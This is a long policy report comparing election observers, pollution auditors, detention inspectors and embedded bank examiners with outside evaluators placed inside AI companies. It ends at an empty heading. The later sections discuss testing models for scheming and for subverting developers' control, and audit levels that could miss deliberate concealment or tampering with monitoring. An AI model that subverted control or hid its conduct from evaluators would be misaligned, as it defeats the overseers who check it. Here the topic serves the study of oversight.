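The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argued that election observers often lead governments to cheat in other ways. A government that wants to win unfairly can stuff ballot boxes, which observers may see, or it can pack the courts, take over the election administration and silence the press, which they are less likely to catch. Good observers make ballot stuffing riskier, so they may push governments towards the other methods. The harm can then last beyond one election, because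 a captured court stays in place and also decides cases that have nothing to do with voting.

Simpser and Donno studied 944 elections between 1990 and 2007 and found that the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom tended to decline after high-quality monitoring. The declines were specific to high-quality monitors, whom governments had reason to fear.

This evidence is weaker than that from the trials because no one assigned the missions at random. Serious missions may simply have gone to countries whose governments would have attacked the courts and newspapers anyway. Simpser and Donno used several statistical methods to allow for this, but these rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Their argument fits what happened in Ghana, where parties also changed tactics when observers arrived. If their argument is right, missions need to watch the courts and broadcasters in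 the months before an election as closely as they watch the ballot boxes, but few have the staff to do so.

### Deterrence, movement and lasting change

The best-supported effect by far is that people cheat less while someone is watching them. Researchers found it in countries with very different governments, using foreign observers, local volunteers and letters. The effects across Russian cities were small, however, so the reduction isn't automatic.

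Whether cheating moves elsewhere seems to depend on what the cheats know and how well organised they are. In Ghana it moved when agents could see the observers and had somewhere convenient to go, especially where one party controlled the area. Most of the other trials could not have detected such movement, so their results are good evidence about the watched stations but not about the election as a whole.

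There is little evidence that observers cause lasting change in conduct. In Armenia, Kocharian's vote share in the runoff was about 4 percentage points lower at stations that observers had visited in the first round, even at those they did not visit again. But the runoff was only two weeks later, and outside the capital, stations visited in the first round were twice as likely as others to be visited in the second, so officials may just have expected the observers to return.

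In Ghana, members of parliament from the most heavily watched constituencies later spent more of their local development funds than those from lightly watched ones. This suggests that politicians may do more for their voters when cheating is harder, though it doesn't show that they would run a cleaner election next time without observers.

Moscow also had a much cleaner count in the presidential election of March 2012 than in the parliamentary vote three months earlier. FREE Policy Briefs reported that independent observers' figures for the city nearly matched the official ones. But there were both tens of thousands of observers and large protests against the December fraud, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In St Petersburg that day, signed records from 269 polling stations gave Vladimir Putin about 50 percent of the vote, while the official result was 65 percent. Officials there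 had apparently changed the totals after the records left the stations.

None of these trials can measure fraud that affects every polling station equally. If a government bars the strongest opposition candidate, its own candidate gains votes everywhere, and the difference between watched and unwatched stations stays the same. The same is true if state television ignores the opposition for a year, or if a central commission adds five points to every result. A trial's results could show that observers eliminated fraud at their stations even if the election was decided before they arrived.

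The trials also do not measure the effect of a mission's presence in the country as a whole. A president who hears that observers are coming may cancel a plan to cheat, which would improve conduct at every polling station without widening the gap between observed and unobserved ones. To measure this effect, researchers would have to randomly assign observers to some national elections and not others, and governments are unlikely to let them.

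## Inspectors who are paid by, or live with, those they inspect

In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors hired by factories reported that 93 percent of the factories in one sample met the limit for soot and dust. Independent engineers measured the same factories and found 59 percent over the limit. An auditor paid by a factory has a lot to gain by pleasing it, unlike the volunteers in the election trials, who had little to gain by pleasing the officials they watched.

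Capture happens when inspectors gradually come to serve the interests of those they inspect. It can happen without a bribe, and a safeguard against one cause of capture may do nothing to prevent the others.

### How inspectors become captured

An auditor who depends on a client's fee risks losing it by writing a harsh report. AI companies and evaluators have not agreed on a way around this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". METR takes no fee from Anthropic, while Accenture sells services based on Anthropic's products.

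A company that can pick who inspects it will prefer someone lenient, even if somebody else pays the inspector, so inspectors gain by being known for leniency. Similarly, an examiner who hopes to work for a bank next year has a reason not to annoy its managers now.

Inspectors may also grow close to the people they inspect. After a few months of shared lunches, an inspector may believe the staff's explanations more readily than an outsider would, and find it more awkward to accuse them. Finally, inspectors often depend on the company for information. If a manager can choose to answer a question in an hour or in three weeks, the inspector has a reason to stay on good terms with that manager.

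### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state pollution board a yearly audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure its pollution. The High Court included safeguards when it created the scheme. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

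These safeguards did not work well. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average for an audit, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the pollution board in 2009 and 2010. Their trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

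- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced "back-checks", in which they repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

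Near the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might.

| Measurements near the end of the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

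"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The engineers found no cluster of readings in that range, so auditors had probably made up many of their numbers. If factories had simply cleaned up just enough to comply, the engineers would have found a cluster there too. A reading slightly under the limit also looks more believable than a very low one.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the new rules did more than attract more honest auditors. Better incentives were enough to change what auditors in Gujarat wrote, although some researchers had argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. But these auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory, so the trial is weaker evidence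 about inspectors who work beside the same people every day.

### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than those under the old rules. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, it fell to 0.11.

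Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The pollution board's penalties probably explain this. The board issued a closure warning or cut off electricity or water in over 70 percent of cases where a factory polluted at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where a factory was less than 50 percent over. Honest reports seem to have changed factories' behaviour mainly where the board was likely to act on them.

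The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few factories to test each one separately. The changes also support each other:

- Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still make up the numbers.
- Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, whatever the back-checks found.
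- Without a higher fee, an assigned auditor might not be able to afford the measurements.

The evidence about the separate parts is weaker. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they now expected engineers to check those factories too. Neither difference was randomly assigned, so both could have other causes.

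Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warned that the results might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment of auditors. But another clause still refers to audits assigned by the company responsible for the project, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warned that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If companies pay their auditors directly, India will have adopted only part of what worked in Gujarat.

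### Contracted inspections of US immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) holds people in its own centres, private prisons and county jails. Since 2007 it has paid a company, the Nakamoto Group, to inspect many of them. The jails did not pay their inspector, but ICE had its own reason to want good results, because it needed the beds and Congress had barred it from continuing to fund a facility that failed two overall evaluations in a row.

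The Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), examined these inspections in *ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018). The report compared them with inspections by ICE's own Office of Detention Oversight, which is separate from the division that runs detention.

| | Nakamoto Group | Office of Detention Oversight |
|---|---|---|
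| Standards checked | 39 to 42 | 15 or 16 |
| Usual size of team | 3 to 5 | 6 or 7 |
| Time on site | 3 days | 3 days |
| Interviews with detainees | 85 to 100 reported, none seen in private | About 30, in private |
| Facilities inspected each year | About 100 | About 30 |
| Problems found at the same 29 facilities in 2016 | 209 | 475 |

Nakamoto's teams had to check more than 650 items in three days. Some inspectors accepted a brief answer from staff or read the policy instead of looking at what the facility did. One inspector didn't check any records before reporting that drivers had the right licences. At another facility, nobody could call the Inspector General's complaints line, yet a Nakamoto inspector wrote that it worked from several housing units. Staff fixed the fault the following day.

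The interviews were mostly short group conversations in front of guards. Inspectors first asked detainees whether they spoke English, and on one occasion a guard translated. Several ICE employees thought little of the inspections, and the Inspector General quoted one comment that they were "very, very, very difficult to fail".

The Inspector General's staff watched only two inspections of each kind, so they may have seen unusually bad or good ones. The comparison at 29 facilities is stronger evidence. ICE's own office found more problems there than Nakamoto did, even though it checked fewer than half as many standards. Independence can't explain the difference, since the office is part of ICE and Nakamoto was an outside company. The office's inspectors had fewer things to check, more time to look, clearer instructions and private interviews, while Nakamoto's inspectors had an impossible checklist.

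ICE announced both kinds of inspection in advance, and its field staff said this let managers temporarily change their practices to pass. The DHS Inspector General's office had avoided this problem by visiting five facilities unannounced for its report *Concerns about ICE Detainee Treatment and Care at Detention Facilities* (2017).

### Problems that inspectors found again and again

Problems that inspectors found often went unfixed. In 2016, ICE's field offices replied to only 12 of the 25 correction plans that followed the Office of Detention Oversight's inspections. Some facilities replied that they would not change. Several kept strip-searching every new arrival, although the standards required reasonable suspicion, and inspectors repeatedly recorded the violation. ICE also granted waivers from important standards, including one on fire safety.

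ICE could have reduced its payments to contractors that broke the rules, but DHS OIG's *ICE Does Not Fully Use Contracting Tools* (2019) found that it imposed financial penalties only twice between October 2015 and June 2018, despite recording thousands of failures.

ICE also had 35 monitors who worked on site at 54 facilities. They saw conditions daily or weekly, and in the 2017 financial year they recorded 6,216 problems and resolved 4,331 of them. This seems to be a better record than either kind of inspection had. But the monitors had no authority to order changes and needed the local ICE office to back them. According to DHS OIG, the arrangement worked well where local managers cared about conditions, but some managers elsewhere considered the monitors "a nuisance".

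Congress later told the Office of Detention Oversight to inspect most facilities twice a year, which would have addressed the complaint that it visited too rarely. But oversight weakened as detention grew. In March 2025 the department cut most of the staff of two other offices that handled detainees' complaints. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported that inspections fell sharply that year. By early 2026 ICE was holding about 70,000 people, nearly twice as many as in 2017.

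### Examiners who work inside banks

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who work inside large banks. In the United States, most of these examiners come from the Federal Reserve (the central bank) or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The law allows them to demand a bank's records and makes it a crime to obstruct an examination.

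Supervisors can also make a bank fix problems. They give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (least concern) to 5. When they find a problem, they usually start with a private notice that describes it and sets a timetable for fixing it. If the bank does too little, they can issue a public order, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

Banks pay fees for their supervision, but they can't dismiss an examiner or withhold the fee after a bad rating. They have some choice of supervisor, though, because they can switch between a state and a national charter. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) cites a study which found that banks that switch typically get a better rating from their new supervisor.

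Under a 2004 law, a senior examiner who has led the supervision of a bank must generally wait a year before working for it. The Federal Reserve extended this restriction to more of its staff in 2016. Regulators also move senior examiners to a different bank, commonly after about five years. Rotation limits friendships between examiners and bank staff, but the regulator loses knowledge, since a new examiner may need months to understand a large bank.

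### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His confidential 2009 report, which later became public, described "excessive deference" to banks. Supervisors had been less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

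Beim's report also says that examiners inside the banks depended on the bankers' goodwill for information, and that many thought "a non-confrontational style" would help them keep that goodwill, as quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. Under that plan, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency would have moved examiners out of the banks' offices. Working on site gets examiners faster answers, but it also gives them more reason to avoid conflict.

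Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked as an examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. Her superiors disagreed and, by her account, pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published excerpts in September 2014. In one, a senior supervisor described a Goldman deal as "legal but shady", though his team challenged the bank only mildly. The New York Fed denied her account and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether she had been right about Goldman. Her superiors may have honestly disagreed with her about the policy. Still, the caution in the recordings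 resembles what Beim had described two years before she arrived.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk since 2020 but issued no formal finding on them until late 2022. Fed staff began work on an enforcement agreement around August 2022, but the bank collapsed before they finished it.

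The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also looser rules and a change in Federal Reserve policy that had made supervisors less assertive. Staff felt they needed more evidence before they could act. The supervisors had access and legal powers but were too slow to use them, which can happen even when supervisors are not friends with bankers.

### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

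A few failures can't show whether supervision works on average. As with prison visits, simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would mislead, because supervisors spend more time on large and risky banks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser avoided this problem by comparing the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts with similar banks that ranked lower in their own districts. This was possible because a medium-sized bank might be among the largest in one district but not in another. Internal records of supervisors' hours showed that the largest banks in each district got extra attention.

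Banks that got more attention from supervisors had 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans as a share of their lending, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. A 20 percent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent drop in earnings volatility. Growth and profits were not noticeably lower at these banks.

This is good evidence that supervision can reduce risk, though not proof. For example, the largest bank in a district may face less competition, which could also make it safer. All three researchers worked at the New York Fed, which had an interest in the answer. Hirtle and colleagues also measured total supervisory attention, not the effect of stationing examiners inside banks, so their result doesn't show whether examiners should work inside the bank or visit from outside.

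### What bank examiners have that AI evaluators lack

| | Examiners at a large US bank | Embedded evaluators at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for their access | Federal law | An agreement with the company |
| Who can end it | The government | The company |
| If the company ignores a problem | They can order changes, fine it or limit its growth | They can criticise it publicly, within the agreed terms |
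| Taking a job with the company | Senior examiners usually wait a year | No comparable legal restriction |
| What the public learns | Formal orders, but not ratings or most findings | The evaluators' reports, after any redactions |

The evaluators have the advantage only in the last row. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank could not read the 31 findings in time to react, whereas METR told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. But a bank supervisor who finds a serious problem can forbid the bank to expand until it is fixed, while METR can't stop Anthropic from training its next model.

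## Standards and laws on evaluators' access to AI companies

US law gives bank examiners the right to enter a bank, but AI evaluators in the United States need an invitation from the company. Evaluators have published the terms they think an invitation should include. The European Union has given a public authority the power to demand access to a frontier model, while California, New York and Britain still let companies decide whether to grant access.

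### What evaluators ask for

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also staff of Transluce and METR, who stood to get the work. They set five conditions:

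- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only through a time-limited process, to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
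- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing, and evaluators can count on funding even if they criticise it.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture would probably fail the first condition because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. The third condition is harder to apply. Anthropic defended its cuts to METR's acceleration study as protection for commercially sensitive information, and intellectual property is one of the permitted grounds. The letter doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is critical. SecureBio, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, has a narrower rule that developers have no authority to redact its results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings.

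The signatories cited AEF-1 as an example of turning such conditions into a standard. The forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results. For example, the company must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including certain shareholdings.

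Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the checklist. It covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they did so last year or are discussing a job there. METR could therefore answer "No" for its study of Anthropic although one team member had job talks with the company, which METR disclosed elsewhere in the report. The checklist in METR's earlier report on four companies didn't mention that one contributor, Tom Cunningham, had recently left OpenAI, one of the four.

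Medical and scientific journals closed this gap long ago. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission. AEF-1 could easily adopt a similar period. Because the rule would only require disclosure, it wouldn't shrink the small pool of people who can do this work.

AEF-1 also doesn't explicitly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Bak-Coleman pointed out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work. American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

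A longer checklist could fix these problems. But Bak-Coleman also noted that evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, even with no shares, job offer or fee, and a longer checklist couldn't fix that.

### Testing a company's claims

Apollo Research has proposed that, once evaluators are inside a company, the company state its safety claims and the evaluators then try to verify or falsify them. This gives a small team a definite task in a company with thousands of staff. At OpenAI, Apollo planned to test four such claims about whether models might subvert their developers' control.

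The access evaluators need depends on the claim they are checking. Testing the finished model can't establish that training did not reward subversion, or that the model never attempted subversion inside the company. To check the first claim, evaluators would have to examine the training itself, which Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment. This can cover versions of the model saved during training, transcripts of its attempts at tasks, the reward signals, and how staff responded to warning signs. To check the second claim, evaluators would need records of how employees had used the model.

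The weakness of this method is that a company could pass by making only modest claims. Apollo responds in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) that every developer must be able to make the same four claims confidently to continue safely. A company that declined to make one would at least have to do so openly.

### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators with very different access can all report finding no serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell such findings apart. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

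| Level | Main access | Duration | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; its chain of thought; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Months at least | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
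| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine any decision | Several years | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all computing; several independently chosen teams; inspections at short notice | Continuous | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second, the auditor might repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor could rule out determined deception by the company only at the fourth level.

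By these definitions, METR's acceleration study falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR's staff interviewed employees and saw computing records, as at AAL-2, but didn't test the unreleased models, which even AAL-1 would normally involve. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

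They estimated, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. One AAL-2 audit at each of the six companies in the White House accord would therefore cost at least about $6 million. These companies can easily afford that, so the shortage of qualified people probably limits audits more than money does. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would also have to pay.

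### Why companies want limits

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, sees outside assessment mainly as a supplement to a company's own. Outsiders can confirm that the company ran its tests properly, test its conclusions with different methods, or add expertise it lacks. Developers may bring them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Leaving that choice to the company makes sense when a specialist is testing for one biological danger, but it suits an independent check less well, because the company can keep outsiders away from an early decision it later regrets.

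Companies limit evaluators' access mainly to protect security, trade secrets and customers' data. The limit on customers' data is the least contentious, since the open letter's signatories also accept an exception for it. Security is a stronger objection to deep access, because each additional person who can reach a model's internals creates another opportunity to steal or tamper with it. But a company already manages this risk with its own researchers, and it can give evaluators the same locked-down computers. In its September principles, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication.

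Trade secrets are the hardest to deal with, because evaluators have often worked with competitors or will do so later. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. These measures would help the evaluators reach a sound conclusion, but readers still couldn't check it.

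Secure hardware might eventually help when both sides have secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a report on "double-blind" tests, in which the company can't see the evaluator's questions and the evaluator can't see the company's model. The test would run in an enclave, a protected part of a computer where the machine's owner can't read the memory or replace the program. Two millionaires could use an enclave to learn who is richer without revealing their wealth, if they agreed beforehand on a public program to compare the figures. A model test is harder, and encryption alone isn't enough for it, because the company's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for marking the answers are both secret, so neither side can inspect the whole program.

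### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders the strongest rights. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from companies. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the software interface that customers use, or for deeper technical access, including to source code. But the Act doesn't provide for experts to work permanently in a company's offices, so they would have to know what to ask for.

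The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models but not to hire outsiders to do so. A code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, adds that duty. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code sets out when independent assessment is required. Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or unless they searched early and found nobody suitable. The company chooses the evaluator, so it could choose a lenient one. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

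California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use outside assessors, and to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing a new model. A company can comply by disclosing that no outsider was involved. But it can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so a firm promise of access in that framework would be enforceable. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

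On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further California laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills, while a software trade association warned that California would create its own audit regime before national and international standards were ready. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the verification scheme as voluntary. The two laws will help determine who is qualified to audit AI companies, but they don't require frontier companies to give auditors access.

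The US federal government has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when a coalition asked President Trump to release it in a letter published by ARI (2026). Without the text, the public couldn't tell what the government examined or what it did with the results.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and has no legal power to demand them, so Anthropic, for example, could decline to submit its latest model. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* aims to build a market of private assurance firms and counted 524 of them in 2024. Few are likely to be able to test a frontier model.

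| Rules | Who may examine the company or its models | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the results | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | The Commission | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | The company | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | No separate fine, but the company must show in another way that it complies with the Act |
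| California, SB 53 | Nobody by right | The company | The public reads the company's account | None, unless the company breaks its own framework (up to $1 million per violation) |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Approved bodies, if a company hires them | The company | At least the company | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody by right | The company | The public reads the company's account | None for refusing an evaluator |
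| Britain | The AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | Both sides, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | Bad publicity |

Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that giving evaluators only shallow access could undermine the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Governments may soon struggle to verify companies' claims about loss of control over AI, and rules that require companies to publish such claims are of little use to regulators who can't verify them.

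### Voluntary access, private auditors or government staff

The best argument for voluntary access is that it can start immediately. METR's team was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's offer, while California's registry may not open until 2029. Early pilots also let evaluators find out what they need before legislators write it into law.

The main objection is that companies choose their own examiners and can dismiss them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists notes that safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on assessors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, the system would resemble the one in Gujarat, where paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random made them more honest.

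A second option is to require companies to admit private auditors. Supporters compare this with financial audits. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to check companies' financial claims. Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored California's SB 813, wants governments to set safety goals and licensed private bodies to work out how to test for them. Private bodies can hire specialists and change their methods faster than a government agency. But decades of compulsory audits did not prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and Congress set up a public board to oversee auditors only after them, in 2002. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI from the start.

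The main objection to compulsory audits comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The paper cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure. A law that requires companies to pass a poor test would give them official-looking certificates that mean little.

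A third option is to station government staff in the companies, as the United States does with its largest banks. Only a government can penalize a company for refusing access, and officials can see national security information that private evaluators can't. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 probably requires government involvement. Officials could also stay for years without needing a company's goodwill.

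Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the US government should secure permanent access for private evaluators rather than place its own officials inside AI companies. He thinks the government lacks the expertise to do the evaluations itself, and that any agency that built a team might lose authority over AI to a rival agency, which would sideline the team. He also expects employees to stop talking in front of officials, and says that if a company added officials to an internal chat channel, "the channel would go quiet". He considers permanent officials inside private companies too intrusive, and compares them with the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese firms.

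In his plan, a few outside evaluators would always be present at each company, reading its internal messages, examining its records and asking to speak to executives. They could not give orders but could alert the government, which would decide what to do. He would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, so he would begin with the White House telling companies what it wants. Companies might well comply to avoid trouble. But without a law, an administration could end the access with a phone call or use it to put pressure on companies it disliked.

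Leicht concedes that evaluators who know a company well may be reluctant to confront it. He expects this to matter less once the government guarantees their access, because they will no longer need the company's approval to stay. Guaranteed access should remove the fear of not being invited back, which a checklist cannot do. It would do less to counter friendship and habit, since the New York Fed's examiners deferred to banks even though the banks had no power to remove them.

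## What carries over from prisons and elections to AI evaluations, and what does not

When an evaluator with guaranteed access reports that nothing is wrong, outsiders still have to decide how much to trust the report. The company may be safe, but the evaluator may also have missed a problem or played it down, or the company may have redacted the passage that described it.

### When a clean report should change an outsider's mind

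A simple model separates these possibilities. Let a be the chance that observers come across a serious problem if one exists, r the chance that they report what they saw, and p the chance that their finding reaches the public in a form readers can recognise. If observers never raise false alarms, a clean report appears despite a problem with probability 1 − a × r × p. An outsider who first put the chance of a problem at q should then lower it to:

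q(1 − arp) / [q(1 − arp) + (1 − q)]

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 companies have a serious problem, so the chance that any one company has a problem starts at 20 percent. If a is 0.6, observers come across the problem at 120 of them. If r is 0.8, they report it at 96, and if p is 0.9, 86 of those reports become public. Of the 914 companies with clean reports, 114, or about 12 percent, have a hidden problem.

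| a (observers meet it) | r (they report it) | p (the public learns of it) | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Any | Any | 0 | 20% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured a, r or p at an AI company. Because the model multiplies them, one low value keeps the product low. In the second row, better access would lower the chance of a problem only from 18 to 16 percent, while letting the public read the findings would lower it to 12 percent. A company that gives evaluators a lot of access and then redacts heavily therefore does little to reassure outsiders.

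In prisons and elections, these values have sometimes been low. ICE's contracted inspectors found fewer than half as many problems as the agency's own office did at the same facilities, so their a was low. The lenient election missions in Kelley's research had a low r. METR's r seems fairly high, at least when it is judging the quality of Anthropic's arguments. In May 2026 METR published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of the staff survey that Anthropic had cited.

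The model leaves out false alarms, which observers do sometimes raise, as the OAS may have done in Bolivia. It also leaves out how the three chances affect each other. The Red Cross accepts a p close to zero because it expects silence to get it into more prisons and make officials more candid. Finally, the model does not account for readers' different beliefs before they see the report. Someone who thought a problem as likely as not would still put the chance at 36 percent after the clean report in the first row, so a critic and a supporter of the company could both read the report correctly and still disagree.

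### Announced and silent redactions

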